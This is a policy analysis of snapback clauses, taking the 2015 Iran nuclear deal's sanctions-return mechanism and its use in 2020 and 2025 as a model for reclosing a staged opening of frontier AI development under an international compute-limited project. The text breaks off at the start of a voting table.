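# Snapback clauses as a model for reversing a staged opening of frontier AI development

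## What is a snapback clause, and what would it reverse in AI?

A snapback clause is a provision in a treaty or United Nations resolution that restores lifted restrictions by default. Once one party complains, the restrictions return unless the states concerned decide by a deadline to keep them lifted. The best-known example was in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it in August 2025, and UN sanctions on Iran returned a month later. No agreement on artificial intelligence has such a clause, and the staged opening of frontier AI development that one would reverse exists so far only in proposals.

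Suppose a group of governments has founded a single international project and forbidden everyone else to build AI as capable as the project's. After some years, they let others into frontier development under inspection, first a couple of national laboratories and then a handful of companies with a higher limit on what they may train. An inspector then finds that one company has far exceeded its limit. Some governments want to bar everyone except the project again, at least until they understand what happened. Others refuse because they have built industries on the permissions they received.

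The exclusive phase is the period in which only the project may develop the most capable ("frontier") AI. The staged opening is the process of permitting other developers to do so, step by step. Reclosure means withdrawing those permissions, making the project the only lawful frontier developer again.

### The exclusive phase

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an early and uncompromising version. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no settled definition but roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. Under the proposal, one highly secure facility, backed by many member states, would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI, and a global moratorium would apply to everyone else. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal.

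The moratorium needs a limit that inspectors can check, so Hausenloy and colleagues based it on compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Chips are physical objects, and large clusters of them are hard to hide, unlike algorithms or data. The proposed limit was 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. Signatory states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs and would verify one another's enforcement. They would also cut off exports of AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

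Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly left political feasibility aside. They suggested that national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty, but they gave no procedure for ending the monopoly or for restoring it afterwards. Miotti and Akash Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) envisaged an opening in which the consortium would make room for innovation once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial.

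A more recent proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), calls for "at least a short-term monopoly" and includes a draft treaty. Under that draft, members may train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP only with the project's approval, and only under oversight that checks they are not giving it the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The arrangement is interim, with a definitive one due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The project could open development in stages without a new treaty by approving more applications or by raising the threshold, which the draft also allows.

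### Opening by steps

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) gives the simplest model of the opening itself. It assumes a treaty that caps the compute anyone may use to train an AI. Each time the parties find that an agreed "relaxation condition" holds, the cap rises. A "termination condition" ends the agreement permanently, though the distinction isn't sharp, because raising the cap until it constrains nobody has the same effect.

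One condition Finke considers is the creation of a global AI project, with all other developers still under the original cap. This is the exclusive phase, but it is reached by loosening a general limit. The project is a first loosening, and the opening to others comes later.

Choosing the condition is difficult. Finke grades each candidate on whether it tracks the level of risk, whether states can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed date is trivial to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it barely tracks risk. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks risk much better but has hardly any precedent. Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions.

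Drafters of a staged opening would find little to copy in older treaties. Finke reviewed the main agreements on nuclear arms, missile defence, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the agreement altogether. They mostly regulate how a single unhappy member leaves. Finke remarks that the way to weaken or end an AI agreement "has received little attention". Finke's own conditions determine when the cap rises, but none of them lowers it again.

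### Trigger, default, deadline

A snapback clause supplies that missing direction and has three parts. The trigger is the event or notice that starts the procedure. The default is the outcome if the parties cannot agree, and in a snapback clause it favours restriction. The deadline is the date on which the default takes effect.

Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, further divides the trigger into who may use it and what standard they must apply. In the Iran case, any state in the deal could act on its own belief that another party was seriously failing to perform, and the delay was thirty days. Galbraith argues that drafters can set each of these separately. They might require two states to act together, or let an international official decide. The standard can range from complete discretion to a precise test, and the delay from nothing to years.

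The default is the unusual part, and it only makes sense in light of the Security Council veto. A Council decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These members often use their veto. In 2024 vetoes blocked seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986 (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2026).

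A veto in the UN Security Council protects the status quo. One permanent member can block new sanctions or keep existing ones in place, as the United States did with the sanctions on Iraq after the first Gulf War. A snapback clause reverses the vote. The Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted, rather than whether to reimpose them, so a veto brings them back. In *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015), Galbraith noted how far this shifts the balance, since relief lasts only if every permanent member at least tolerates it.

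Any body in which some members can block a decision could use a snapback clause, including the Security Council and the board of an AI project. The alternatives look different when compared by what each would do if the governments in the invented case above deadlocked.

If reimposing restrictions takes an ordinary vote, deadlock leaves the field open, so governments that profit from the opening only have to prevent a decision. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, counts enforcement as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes, and gives the United States 52 percent. Washington alone could therefore stop the project from acting against an American company.

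A sunset clause ends a provision on a fixed date. If the date applies to the restrictions, deadlock again favours opening. In Finke's recommended scheme, the parties must agree to extend the limits beyond year five, so a failure to agree would seem to end them. Drafters could instead apply the date to the permissions, so that deadlock would close the field. This is much closer to a snapback, but the closure would come on the set date whether or not anyone had broken a rule, and a violation the day after a renewal would go unanswered until the next renewal was due.

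A right to withdraw works differently again, because it normally frees only the state that leaves. The United States used such a right in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In the AI case, a government angered by another's violation could use it to escape its own limits, but could not reimpose limits on the violator. The result might well be a race rather than reclosure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable.

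### What would have to come back

The analogy with sanctions holds reasonably well for the reversed vote, because a voting procedure can be used in other settings. It is weaker for the restrictions that the vote restores. When sanctions return, exporters stop shipping and banks freeze accounts, so the target mainly loses future trade, whereas reclosure has to stop people from using what they already have.

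Some of what they have is hardware, which inspectors can at least find. The rest includes model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to halt development early. They argue that once a system exists that could do catastrophic harm just by running, controls on training are no longer enough and governments must also police how people use finished models, which is far more intrusive.

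The contrast is imperfect because the returning UN measures included a binding demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, as Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association pointed out in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*. This demand is the closest thing in the Iran case to reclosure, since it orders a state to stop using its own plant. It is also the part that other states cannot carry out simply by declining to trade.

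Reinstating the old compute limit after a failed opening would not restore the original situation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that pace held through a three-year opening, a developer under the old limit could do what had once taken 27 times as much compute. The parties would therefore need to agree on a return baseline, the state of affairs they would go back to if the opening failed, such as each country's share of compute.

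Chips that pile up under an agreement form a compute overhang, capacity that would speed up a race if the agreement collapsed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a formal model to show how this affects timing. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After a two-year pause in which both keep adding chips, it needs fewer than six, although the gap in capability has not changed. This shortens the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point at which answering it no longer restores the other side's position. A snapback deadline has to fit inside that window, and a staged opening would hardly lengthen it, since its purpose is to let more developers build.

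Existing AI proposals cover relaxing limits in far more detail than restoring them. Scher and colleagues list what might justify lifting theirs: a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend), expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. They also provide for later changes to the rules, with major changes requiring consensus on a council that initially consists of the United States and China, but a relaxed limit would return only if someone decided to restore it.

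The main exception is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who presented the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, wants progress under the deal to be reversible. If it breaks down, each side would destroy the compute the other has built since the deal began, either with kill switches or by attacking the other's new data centres, which would be in third countries so that an attack would not start a world war. This would remove hardware, which no sanctions clause does, but it would not restore a monopoly, because Plan A spreads AI among several companies and countries from the outset. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers monitoring and mutual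 destruction in detail but has no decision procedures, which the Iran deal's negotiators worked out almost to the day.

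## How did the Iran deal make the return of sanctions automatic?

Two documents set out the Iran procedure. The JCPOA, which Iran, six powers and the EU concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015, described how the parties would try to resolve a dispute over a suspected breach. Six days later the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which described how sanctions would return if they failed. The JCPOA needed the resolution because it was not a binding agreement and could not commit the Council, as Opinio Juris' *Those “Snap-Back” Sanctions in the Iran Deal Have a Pretty Big Loophole* (2015) noted on the day of the deal. In the resolution, the Council used its sanctions powers under Article 41 of the UN Charter, and all member states must carry out such decisions.

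Neither text uses the word "snapback". Richard Nephew, the lead sanctions expert on the US negotiating team, wrote in *Countering misconceptions about sanctions 'snapback'* (Brookings) that the term would have been hard to negotiate and even harder for Iran to justify at home.

On 16 January 2016, the UN Security Council ended its seven earlier resolutions on Iran, four of which imposed sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). It did so after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed that Iran had taken its first agreed steps. The sanctions could return without any such finding by inspectors.

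### Up to 35 days of argument

Under paragraph 36 of the JCPOA, a party that thought another was breaking the deal first took its complaint to the Joint Commission, where all the participants sat, including Iran. The commission had 15 days to settle the matter. If it failed, any participant could refer the issue to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days.

Either the complainant or the accused could also ask for an Advisory Board, alongside a review by the ministers or instead of it. Each side appointed one member, the third was independent, and the board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. The Joint Commission then had at most five days to consider it. If the complainant was still dissatisfied and deemed the issue "significant non-performance", it could stop performing some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

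Without extensions, all this took no more than 35 days. The commission and the ministers could extend their own deadlines by consensus, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) notes that the negotiators set no limit on the number or length of extensions. An accused state could not use extensions to stall, because consensus required the complainant's agreement. A complainant could agree to a delay, as the E3 did in early 2020. Iran Watch's flow chart *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows their complaint of 14 January entering an indefinite extension on 4 February.

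The two documents differ on whether a state must use the dispute process before triggering snapback. Under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, a state notifying the Council had to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that process. In paragraph 10 of the resolution, the Council only "encourages" the parties to use it. In *What You Should Know about “Snapback”*, Pickering and Luers (2020) opposed the Trump administration's attempt to use the clause, arguing that the two texts form a single scheme and that a state must exhaust the process first. The administration treated the resolution as a separate instrument. The drafters could have avoided this disagreement by repeating the JCPOA's requirement in the resolution.

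### Thirty days in the Council

Once a participant state notified the Council, paragraph 11 gave the Council 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Any Council member could submit the draft. If none did within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one and put it to a vote before the 30 days ran out.

If the Council adopted the draft, the sanctions stayed lifted. Otherwise, under paragraph 12, six of the seven old resolutions (all but Resolution 2224 of 2015) applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Paragraph 12 required only that the Council had not adopted the draft, so the sanctions would have returned even if members had never voted.

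There were two ways to stop sanctions from returning. Under paragraph 13, the complaining state could inform the Council that the issue was resolved, which no other state could do. The Council could also "decide otherwise", but that would take an ordinary decision, which any permanent member could veto.

Together, the dispute process and the Council's deadline allowed at most 65 days without an agreed extension. Whether that was fast enough depended on Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. At the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015), where the Council adopted the resolution, US ambassador Samantha Power said the deal would lengthen this from two or three months to a year.

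The 65-day procedure fit easily into a year, but it would have used up most or all of the earlier margin. The limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks therefore gave the procedure enough time to work. That margin depended on Iran's compliance, and in 2025 Kelsey Davenport wrote in Just Security that Iran's violations since 2019 had brought it technically to the threshold of nuclear weapons. An AI clause with a similar timetable would also need limits that keep a violator at least a few months from its goal.

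### One question, asked the other way round

The table compares the reversed vote with an ordinary one. The divisions in the Council are invented, but the voting rule is real, and a resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto to pass.

| Position in the Council | Ordinary vote: "Reimpose sanctions?" | Reversed vote: "Keep sanctions lifted?" |
|---|---|---|
| Russia opposes sanctions, the other 14 want them back | Russia vetoes, sanctions stay lifted | Draft gets one vote, sanctions return |
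| The United States wants sanctions back, the other 14 do not | Draft gets one vote, sanctions stay lifted | The United States vetoes, sanctions return |
| Eight vote yes to the question, seven abstain | Draft fails, sanctions stay lifted | Draft fails, sanctions return |
| All 15 want sanctions to stay lifted | Draft fails, sanctions stay lifted | Draft passes, sanctions stay lifted |

In the second row, a single permanent member prevails against the rest of the Council. Nephew, writing for the Center on Global Energy Policy (2020), described the veto as "enlisted rather than sidestepped". Western negotiators feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions, and also that the sanctions would fall short of the nine votes needed, since the six powers could hold at most six of the Council's 15 seats. The reversed vote removed both problems because a complainant with a veto needed no allies.

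Germany was in a weaker position because it could send the notice like the others but had no veto. To bring sanctions back, it would have needed a permanent member to block the draft or at least seven members not to vote for it.

The drafters also used a default in the opposite direction. States that wanted to sell Iran sensitive nuclear goods had to apply through a special procurement channel, and the Joint Commission made a recommendation on each proposal. Under paragraph 16, that recommendation stood unless the Council rejected it by resolution within five working days, so a recommended sale would go ahead if the Council deadlocked. The resolution thus made permission the default for single transactions and restriction the default for the regime as a whole, a combination that could suit an AI agreement with many routine applications and a few serious disputes.

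### A complaint without a judge

A complainant's own belief that there had been "significant non-performance" was enough to start the process, and neither the deal nor Resolution 2231 defines "significant". No court had to rule on the claim, and IAEA inspectors did not have to find a breach. The IAEA had to report concerns to the Council, but a complainant did not have to wait for a report. The Council said it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the Advisory Board, but it was not required to.

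One state could restore sanctions unilaterally, which made the trigger hard to obstruct but also easy to abuse. Lieu, a Democratic congressman who opposed the deal, still counted this power among its "major accomplishments". Nephew recalled that none of the negotiators was entirely comfortable with it, largely because they feared it gave one Security Council member too much power over the others. After the Trump administration tried to use it in 2020, he conceded that the sceptics had been right.

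The list of participants in paragraph 10 included Iran, so on a literal reading Iran could also have notified the Council, but the only result would have been sanctions on Iran. Its real remedy against a Western breach was to stop carrying out its own commitments. The list also named the United States but made no provision for a state that later left the deal, and that gap was at the centre of the 2020 dispute.

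### All of it, or none

Once the deadline passed, the old resolutions returned in full, including restrictions that would otherwise have expired on schedule. The UN arms embargo, for example, was due to end after five years and the missile restrictions after eight, but a later snapback would restore the older versions of both. In this report's terms, the return baseline was the set of UN rules in force before the deal. The Council could restore these rules by listing six resolution numbers, but that would not remove any centrifuges Iran had built in the meantime.

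Resolution 2231 was to expire after ten years, but paragraphs 9 and 12 cancelled that expiry if a snapback restored the old resolutions. The sanctions would return by default, and any permanent member could then keep them in place by vetoing a new resolution to lift them.

The drafters let three kinds of work continue even after a snapback: converting part of the Fordow enrichment plant to make stable isotopes, shipping surplus enriched uranium abroad, and redesigning the Arak reactor to produce less plutonium. All three made Iran's programme less dangerous, so stopping them would have been counterproductive.

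In *What's Really Wrong with the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Satloff (2015), the executive director of the Washington Institute, a think tank, attacked the all-or-nothing design on the day of the agreement. Satloff compared the design to a legal system in which the death penalty is the only punishment for any crime, and argued that small and medium violations would go unpunished in practice.

Levine (2015), a former Senate committee staffer, replied in *The Truth about Enforcing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* that governments had plenty of options short of full snapback. Levine cited a case from November 2014, under the interim agreement that preceded the JCPOA, when the IAEA reported that Iran had fed uranium into an advanced centrifuge. The other powers protested, Iran stopped, and the diplomats wrote clearer language. Governments could also restore some of their own sanctions or suspend joint projects.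 The UN Security Council could adopt a milder resolution, and Levine expected the threat of full snapback to make hesitant members eager to negotiate one.

Levine was right that the text allowed a partial response, since paragraph 36 of the deal let a complainant stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". But Satloff's criticism still applies to the automatic return of UN sanctions. Restoring only some of them required a new agreement among all five permanent members of the Security Council, while the full set returned without a new agreement.

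### Contracts already signed

Companies would have been unlikely to return to Iran if a snapback could make them liable for past business, so Paragraph 14 ruled out applying the restored sanctions retroactively to contracts signed before the snapback. Both Satloff and Opinio Juris saw a loophole in this. Satloff predicted a "stampede" of contracts, some of them hypothetical, signed to shield Iran from any future snapback.

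Nephew answered that the protection covered past conduct, and that the contract itself mattered little. US sanctions punish acts such as delivering goods or paying money, so a delivery after snapback could still draw a penalty even if the contract was signed earlier. The wording of the resolution mostly supports this narrower reading. It protects a contract only if the activities under it, and their execution, are consistent with both the deal and "the previous resolutions", which snapback restores. A long-term contract for something those resolutions banned would not qualify. The Council also emphasised, in paragraph 29, that states should prevent Iran from suing over contracts that the sanctions had stopped.

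### Iran's own snapback

In May 2015 a senior Iranian diplomat told Reuters that Tehran was preparing its own "snapback" in case the West broke its word (*Six world powers agree on Iran 'snapback'*, The Christian Science Monitor). The resulting sentence in paragraph 37 of the JCPOA records Iran's statement that it would treat any reinstatement of sanctions, even a partial one, as grounds to stop performing some or all of its commitments. The Council "notes" the same statement in paragraph 13 of the resolution.

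Satloff thought Iran's threat to break its commitments if sanctions returned made the clause nearly unusable, because only a very large violation would justify ending the deal. Levine objected that the other parties had recorded the threat without accepting it, and that a justified snapback gave Iran no right to break its commitments. Nephew added that almost every treaty, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, lets states leave, and that an Iranian exit would have its own consequences.

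These replies are stronger on the legal point than on the practical one. Whether or not it had the right, Iran could restart its centrifuges and shut out inspectors, and a government filing a complaint had to expect that it might. A snapback would also have ended part of the deal itself, since paragraph 12 closed the procurement channel at the same time. The clause could deter a violation, but a government that used it risked losing the limits it was trying to enforce.

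### Ten years to use it

The snapback clause had an expiry date. Under paragraph 8 of Resolution 2231, all the resolution's provisions would end ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, and the Council would close Iran's nuclear file. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* (2015) gives Adoption Day as 18 October 2015, so the power to restore sanctions would lapse on 18 October 2025. Davenport explained that Iran particularly wanted the file closed to be seen as a normal member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

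Some of the limits on Iran were due to outlast the snapback clause. Iran had agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years, from January 2016 to January 2031. France's ambassador told the Council in 2015 that it must be ready to reinstate sanctions over the next 15 years. But for the last five years of the enrichment limit, reinstating them would have required an ordinary vote, which a permanent member could veto.

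A fixed expiry date also forces states to decide whether to use the power before they lose it. The early steps of a complaint could take up to 35 days, and the Council then had 30 days. A state starting a new complaint in 2025 would therefore have had to begin by about mid-August to allow for the full process. After that, waiting for better evidence or a better offer could mean losing the power. The E3 sent their notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power expired.

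### Why Russia and China agreed

In the spring of 2015, the US and Russian positions on restoring sanctions looked irreconcilable. Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, insisted that the return of sanctions must not depend on Russian or Chinese support, according to *U.S. Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto* (2015), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. She had their recent vetoes on Syria in mind. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's UN ambassador, replied that there could be "no automaticity, none whatsoever", Yoon (2015) reported in mid-May in *Russia Rejects Automatic Sanctions Return If Iran Cheats on Deal*.

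By the end of the month, Western officials told Reuters that the six powers, "Russians and Chinese included", had a tentative agreement, but the details were unsettled and Iran still had to accept it. Gérard Araud, France's ambassador in Washington, had described one French idea, in which sanctions would return automatically and Russia or China would have to propose a vote to stop them. The final clause was similar, except that the Council's president had to call the vote if nobody else did.

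Russia, China and Iran had wanted assurances that the United States could not bring the sanctions back on its own, a risk they thought would grow if a Republican won the presidency in 2016. They did not get those assurances, and Russia got only procedural safeguards. When the Council adopted the resolution by 15 votes to none, Russia's ambassador, Churkin, praised the Joint Commission as a "reliable filter" for disputes and said the Council kept its leading role. At the same meeting, the US ambassador, Power, said that any participant could start a process that "will reinstate" the sanctions. The resolution kept the Council's vote but took away the majority's power to decide the outcome.

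The *Memo* from the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group, calls the clause a significant concession by Russia, China and Iran. According to Nephew, the permanent members each gave up a little of their privileged position because they wanted the deal. To limit the concession, the Security Council decided in paragraph 27 that the JCPOA's provisions should not set precedents for any other state, which on its face includes the reversed vote.

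After the sanctions returned in 2025, Sergey Lavrov, who had also been Russia's foreign minister in 2015, disowned the clause. In remarks published by Iran Watch as *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov’s remarks and answers to media questions* (2025), he said that it had come out of direct talks between Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, and the US secretary of state, John Kerry. He said Iran had accepted the clause because it was confident that it would never violate the deal. Two weeks later he called the clause a "legal trap" and said that Russia had been surprised but had no grounds to object, according to Iran International's *Russia says Iran erred by agreeing to nuclear deal sanctions 'trap'* (2025).

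Zarif blamed Russia for the snapback clause. According to NIAC's *Zarif and Lavrov*, the clause replaced a worse Russian and French plan to suspend sanctions for only six months at a time. Zarif also said the final version was meant to keep any single country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions, according to Iran International. That is half right at best, because the clause let a single country bring the sanctions back without any other country being able to block them.

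Both men were defending their reputations, so the reports from 2015 are probably a better guide. According to those reports, the six powers agreed on the principle of a snapback before taking it to Iran, which fits badly with Lavrov's account of being a bystander. The reports don't settle who proposed the final wording, and the Western officials who described the agreement were anonymous.

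## What happened when states used the Iran snapback?

States have invoked the Iran clause twice. The United States tried it in 2020, and almost no other government accepted that sanctions had returned. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) tried it in 2025, and most of the Security Council accepted the result, though Russia and China did not. Opponents could not block the reversed vote, so both times they argued that the notice meant to trigger it was invalid.

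### 2020: a notice from a state that had left

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and his administration then restored American sanctions. The UN arms embargo on Iran was due to end in October 2020. On 14 August that year, the United States asked the Council to extend the embargo and won only two votes, including its own. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. A snapback would have kept the embargo in place without the Council having to vote for it.

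The dispute was about who counted as a "JCPOA participant State", the phrase that paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 uses for those who may send a notice. The State Department argued in a memo, which Pickering and Luers reprinted with their rebuttal, that the list of participants in paragraph 10, which included the United States, was fixed for good. It reasoned that the drafters had added the word "State" in paragraph 11 to exclude the European Union, so they knew how to narrow the group and could have written "currently participating" if they had meant to exclude states that had left.

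The memo also argued that withdrawing from a non-binding deal could not change rights that came from a Council resolution, and that only the Council could amend its resolutions. For comparison, it cited a resolution on Mali that defined "the Malian parties" as the government and two armed groups. It argued that no single UN member could declare that one of the three was no longer a Malian party.

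Opponents cited the administration's own earlier statements. The White House had said in 2018 that the president was "terminating" US participation. John Bolton, then national security adviser, had told reporters that the United States was not using Resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal". American representatives had said much the same to the International Court of Justice. Pickering and Luers concluded that a state could not give up a participant's duties and keep its rights. They invoked estoppel, the legal principle that bars a state from reversing a position others have relied on. They added that American sanctions had preceded and provoked Iran's breaches, so the United States was complaining of a problem it had caused.

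The American argument was defensible if paragraphs 10 and 11 were read alone. It was much weaker given the clause's purpose, since it would have let a state leave a bargain and still punish the other side for not keeping it. No court was going to settle the question, so the other members of the Council had to. Thirteen of the 15 members opposed the American move, and the E3 said jointly that they could not support it. Indonesia, then president of the Council, took no further action on the notice because members disagreed about it.

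The Council adopted nothing in the 30 days after Pompeo's letter, so if the letter was valid notice, the sanctions were back. The United States declared in September that they were. But nearly all other governments denied that the letter had triggered the snapback and carried on as before, so the automatic default had no effect. The Biden administration withdrew the US claim in February 2021.

### 2025: terms, offers and a deadline

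The E3 had never left the deal and had a stronger complaint. France told the Council that Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits after 2019. By June 2025, Iran held about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of the material.

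The E3 warned for weeks that they would trigger snapback by the end of August unless there was progress. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) lists three conditions for extending the snapback deadline instead. Iran had to resume negotiations (in practice, with the United States), meet its legal obligations to inspectors, and address European concerns about its enriched uranium. Diplomats from both sides met in Geneva on 25 August but did not reach an agreement. The next day Iran announced that inspectors were back in the country and could visit Bushehr, a working power plant that had not been bombed. The E3 sent their notice on 28 August and said they would keep negotiating during the 30 days that followed.

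Iran's main offer came on 9 September in Cairo, where foreign minister Abbas Araghchi and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an arrangement for restarting inspections. Neither published it. Grossi spoke of a clear understanding of inspection procedures, but Araghchi told Iranian television that the two sides would still have to discuss the nature of the access (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The Europeans objected that the arrangement contained no timetable for visiting the bombed sites.

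The two sides also gave different accounts of why the last talks failed. Araghchi suggested that he and the French had made progress on a framework for an extension but that France could not get American approval. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said American officials had missed a meeting in New York. France's ambassador told the Council that Iran had refused even a "minimal demand", including clarity about where the uranium was, and had proposed "intermediate options" in place of talks with Washington. These accounts are compatible, because Iran offered less than the terms required and one of those terms, talks with Washington, depended on a government that was neither in the E3 nor in the deal.

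On 19 September the Council held the vote that Resolution 2231 required. South Korea, as president for the month, put forward a draft with one operative sentence, which said that the old sanctions resolutions "remain terminated". According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

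The draft received four votes, five short of the number it needed, so it failed without a veto. Reversing the vote still decided the outcome. If the Council had held an ordinary vote on reimposing sanctions, the nine members that opposed this draft might have supplied the nine votes needed to pass a resolution, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

Russia and China made one more attempt on 26 September, with a draft that would have postponed the deal's expiry by six months, to 18 April 2026. The vote split the same way, with four in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The draft, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), would have extended both the sanctions relief and the power to restore sanctions. But it required almost nothing of Iran beyond continued "engagement" with the IAEA. Denmark complained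 that it did not call for full cooperation with inspectors, and Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with dates, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

The sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September 2025, which was 00:00 GMT on 28 September (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). Accounts of the episode use both dates. Among other things, the restored resolutions freeze Iranian assets abroad, bar arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement in response. It did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though an Iranian member of parliament had said in August that the legislature needed only 24 hours to approve the first steps towards withdrawal.

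### Two accounts of the law

After the vote of 26 September, Russia's ambassador told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia, China and Iran hold that the E3 had no right to send the notice and did not follow the proper procedure. They conclude that Resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025, which permanently ended the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

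Russia called the E3 "chronic violators" of the deal, and China blamed the United States for wrecking it. Their argument drew partly on the case against the American notice of 2020, when most of the Council had accepted that a state could lose its right to complain through its own conduct. Britain's ambassador replied that the text required only that a participant give notice of what it believed to be a breach. The State Department had read the trigger almost as literally in 2020, but the United States had already announced that it was leaving the deal, and Britain had not.

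Most of the UN has sided with the E3. The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, treats the sanctions as back in force since 27 September 2025. It has put the sanctions committee's website and list of targets back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. But the disagreement has lasted because no one has the authority to end it over the objection of two permanent members. States that accepted the notice treated the sanctions as automatically binding, while the others saw no obligation to comply.

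### A monitoring panel without members

The return of the old resolutions also revived the bodies that had overseen the sanctions. The 1737 Committee, named after a 2006 resolution, handles exemptions and keeps the list of sanctioned people and companies. A panel of experts is supposed to investigate for the committee whether other states and firms are violating the sanctions. The IAEA separately inspects nuclear material in Iran.

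The sanctions committee works by consensus, and Russia and China say it no longer exists. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), a June briefing note, reports that the committee held no meetings in its first nine months. The UN's head of political affairs proposed eight people for the expert panel, but the committee approved none of them, apparently because Russia and China objected. An American proposal to update the sanctions list also failed.

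Western members tried to get round this by using the Council's monthly presidency. In March 2026 the United States held the presidency and added a briefing on the committee's work to the month's programme. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), a note from March, records that Russia and China blocked the programme and the committee's draft report, then forced a vote on whether to hold the meeting. They lost that vote because permanent members have no veto over procedure. Colombia tried again in June, with the same result. Members discussed the committee's work both times, although the committee had not met and had no agreed report.

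The dispute also disrupted the work of committees overseeing sanctions unrelated to Iran. Council members allocate the chairs of all their committees as one package, and Russia and China would not accept a package that included the 1737 Committee. The Western permanent members at first refused to leave it out. By July, the Council had gone longer without committee chairs than at any time since it began recording the appointments in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Each month's Council president filled in, doing only urgent work for the committees on Libya, South Sudan, Yemen and other countries.

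Colombia proposed that the Iran committee choose its chair separately and that the Council then announce all the others. The Western members stopped insisting that the appointments stay in one package, but Russia and China still objected because the plan required the committee to meet. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported that in August the ten elected members and the five about to join them said the delay was undermining the Council's credibility.

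The expert panel's one-year mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, and no members had yet been approved. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to renew it. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said that the Council had already finished with the Iranian nuclear issue and that reviving the sanctions would obstruct diplomacy, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026). Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, explained the vetoes by saying that the experts would have exposed prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners, as Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported.

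| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
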